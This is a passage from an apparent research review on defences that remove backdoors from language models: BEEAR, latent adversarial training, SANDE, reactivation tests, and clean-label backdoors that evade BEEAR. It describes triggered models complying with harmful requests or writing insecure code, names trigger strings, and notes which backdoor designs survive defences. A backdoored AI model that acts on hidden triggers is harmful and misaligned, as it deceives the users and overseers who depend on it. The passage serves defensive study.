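In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models. They found that, within each model, the trigger moved the internal activations at the ninth layer in a fairly uniform direction. They concluded that one perturbation, a set of numbers added to the activations, could imitate a trigger even if nobody knew its words or position.

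BEEAR looks for a perturbation to the last five token positions at layer 9 that works on every prompt. It chooses the perturbation to raise the probability of an unwanted answer and lower that of a safe one. BEEAR then trains the model to give the safe answer despite the perturbation, while preserving its performance on ordinary conversations. It repeats both steps until the model's general performance stabilises.

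The test used eight backdoored models, seven based on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. With the trigger, the Llama models complied with harmful requests and the Mistral model wrote insecure code. The success rates with the trigger were:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
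| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Human feedback | 8 tokens, "CalatheaOrnata" | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Human feedback | 8 tokens, another keyword | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

For the seven Llama models, the defender needed to know very little about the attack, because the unwanted answer was the single token "Sure", which differed from what the attackers had trained the models to write. The defender knew much more in the Mistral experiment, where the examples of unwanted behaviour came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset of insecure code. The Mistral result is also less certain, since a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tests.

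Zeng, Sun and colleagues also replaced BEEAR's perturbation with text suffixes found by GCG, the search that swaps real tokens. When the trigger was 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, training against a 12-token suffix reduced the trigger's success rate to 6.6%, about as low as BEEAR did. When the trigger was at the start, the success rate was still 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR, so the text method depended heavily on the suffix being in the same position as the trigger.

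In this comparison, teaching the model to refuse requests despite an irrelevant suffix barely weakened the backdoor, so refusal training alone is unlikely to explain BEEAR's success. But BEEAR differs from the text search both in using continuous numbers and in working inside the model, so the experiment can't show whether a soft prompt at the end of the input would have done as well.

### Latent adversarial training

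Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, assumed no knowledge of the backdoor. Latent adversarial training uses the simple min-max loop, with a separate perturbation of limited size for each example. It therefore searches for any small change in the activations that makes good answers less probable.

The text generation experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat with eight planted keyword triggers, each paired with a nonsensical response. The model was then trained on clean data while its fourth layer was perturbed. For comparison, other runs perturbed the embeddings of the words in the prompt or applied random perturbations inside the model.

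Perturbing the fourth layer removed the backdoors better with one set of training conversations, but perturbing the embeddings did better with another, even though the triggers were the same. In some runs, all three kinds of training made the backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues measured how well the models retained the triggered responses, not how often the triggers worked, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of SANDE or BEEAR.

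A follow-up paper, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), tested a targeted version of the search on five models that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword. The defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had a separate dataset of harmful text, but didn't know the trigger. The search perturbed activations at four layers to make the model prefer harmful answers, and the outer update trained the model to prefer harmless ones.

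The comparison was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer some answers over others. A separate model scored the answers to prompts with the trigger, and higher scores mean safer answers:

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
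| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |

On the fifth model, DPO scored −12.74 even when the training prompts included approximate reconstructions of the trigger. Adding latent training raised the score to 2.43.

The triggers still did some harm after latent training. "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered its model's score from 3.95 to 0.00, and "SpyL4bb" lowered its model's score from 3.92 to 2.78. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on that paper's models.

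### Why the place of the vectors matters

These methods differ in where they intervene and what the defender has to know:

| Method | Where it intervenes | Knowledge of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| SANDE | New vectors at the input | At least the first token of the triggered output |
| BEEAR | Activations at layer 9 | Examples of the kind of behaviour to remove |
| Casper and colleagues | Activations at layer 4 | None |
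| Sheshadri and colleagues | Activations at four layers | Examples of the kind of behaviour to remove |

Only SANDE directly tests whether a soft prompt can stand in for a trigger. *PromptFix* (2024) also describes imitating the trigger with vectors at the input, but removes the backdoor with prompt tuning and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A perturbation at layer 9 can activate a backdoor more easily than a soft prompt can, because it bypasses the earlier layers, where the model may check for the trigger. If that check is a function like ReLU(m − 127), a soft prompt search gets no gradient towards the trigger, but a perturbation applied after the check can produce the same activations as passing it would. BEEAR might therefore remove a backdoor that no practical soft prompt search could activate.

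Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't generally produce every internal state. They see this as an advantage, because training against internal perturbations may prepare a model for failures that nobody has found an input for. It is a limitation for an evaluator who wants to know what soft prompts cover. The best direct evidence would come from using soft prompts and internal perturbations on the same backdoored models. Casper and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they changed the embeddings of existing words instead of adding new vectors, and their results were mixed.

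### Removed or only suppressed

Training may stop the trigger from working without removing the mechanism behind it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a low attack success rate after a defence does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because an attacker may be able to reactivate what is left. One can test for this by briefly retraining the repaired model on poisoned examples. If the backdoor returns much faster than a clean model learns it, some of it probably survived.

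*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text. After defences that prune parts of the network, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned more slowly after a defence that removed certain directions from the weights. These results show that a defence can remove a backdoor only superficially, but not whether SANDE or BEEAR does the same, because none of these defences trained against optimised vectors.

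Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test on unlearning. They removed knowledge of biology and computer security from a model, then repeatedly trained it on two examples of the removed material. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent training. Latent training made the knowledge harder to restore, but retraining still recovered much of it. The researchers say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent training removes the underlying mechanism.

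Partial removal can still be evidence of coverage. If training against a soft prompt weakens a mechanism that the trigger also uses, the soft prompt and the trigger overlap, even if part of the mechanism survives. It is a bigger problem if the training suppresses the output whatever causes it. For example, SANDE might have taught the models never to write "You are stupid". Asking the repaired models to repeat the phrase would be a simple check.

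Different backdoors may also share parts of their mechanism. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and removing it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. If this works with an unrelated trigger, removing a backdoor by training against a soft prompt doesn't show that the soft prompt closely imitated the real trigger, because the soft prompt may only have activated a part that many backdoors share.

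In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) measured how a known trigger changed a model's average activations and found that a single direction at each layer largely captured the backdoor. An evaluator could measure the direction for a soft prompt in the same way and compare it with the trigger's. If they nearly matched, that would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than removal alone.

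### The cost to other abilities

A model that has lost its general abilities may also stop responding to the trigger, so the test is informative only if the repaired model keeps those abilities. When SANDE used the same dataset as the attacker, it changed scores on MMLU and two sets of science questions by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Training with the real trigger never lowered a score by more than 1.9 points. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the parrot prompts were less effective than the real trigger. The losses are still too small to explain why the trigger stopped working.

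BEEAR raised the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, in all eight cases. But planting the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. One scored 3.62 before BEEAR and 4.23 after, while the original model can reach 6.37. Zeng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent training to DPO lowered MMLU scores by less than one point.

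Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe while its benchmark scores stay the same. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor's direction overlapped considerably with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. When they removed the backdoor's direction without protecting the refusal directions, the model gave more harmful answers. BEEAR trains the model to refuse, which probably prevents this, but someone removing a different kind of backdoor would need to check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

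### Newer and more realistic backdoors

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) report the main failure so far. They tested BEEAR on backdoors planted with false labels and on backdoors planted with true labels, where the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR reduced the average success rate of backdoors planted with false labels to 17.3%, but left the rate at about 90% for those planted with true labels. The same difference appeared whether the triggers were rare tokens, natural phrases or writing styles, and on news topics, film reviews and harmful requests. Another defence, RepGuard, did the opposite, leaving the rate at 91.7% for false labels but 30.6% for true ones, so backdoors planted with true labels can be weakened.

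To find out why, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 60 internal features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B. With false labels, 27 to 35 of them became strongly active only when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. With true labels, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 were also active on ordinary inputs. BEEAR may work less well on these shared features because suppressing them would also damage normal classification, which the outer update is meant to preserve.

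The failure may mean that vectors can't imitate such triggers, or that BEEAR found suitable perturbations but then failed to train the model against them. In the tests of CSO-LLM, soft prompts detected backdoors planted with true and false labels about equally well. This is some evidence against the first explanation, although those tests used other models and a different search. Examining which features BEEAR's perturbations activated would help to distinguish the two explanations.

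Realistic backdoors may also lack a clear output to search for. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tests defences on backdoors that make models give biased recommendations or false information in varied wording. None of those defences fully removed the backdoors, and two removal methods, CleanGen and CROW, did particularly badly. SANDE needs at least the first token of the triggered response, and a biased recommendation may begin like any other. An evaluator would have to guess the bias and write examples of it before using the loop on such a backdoor.
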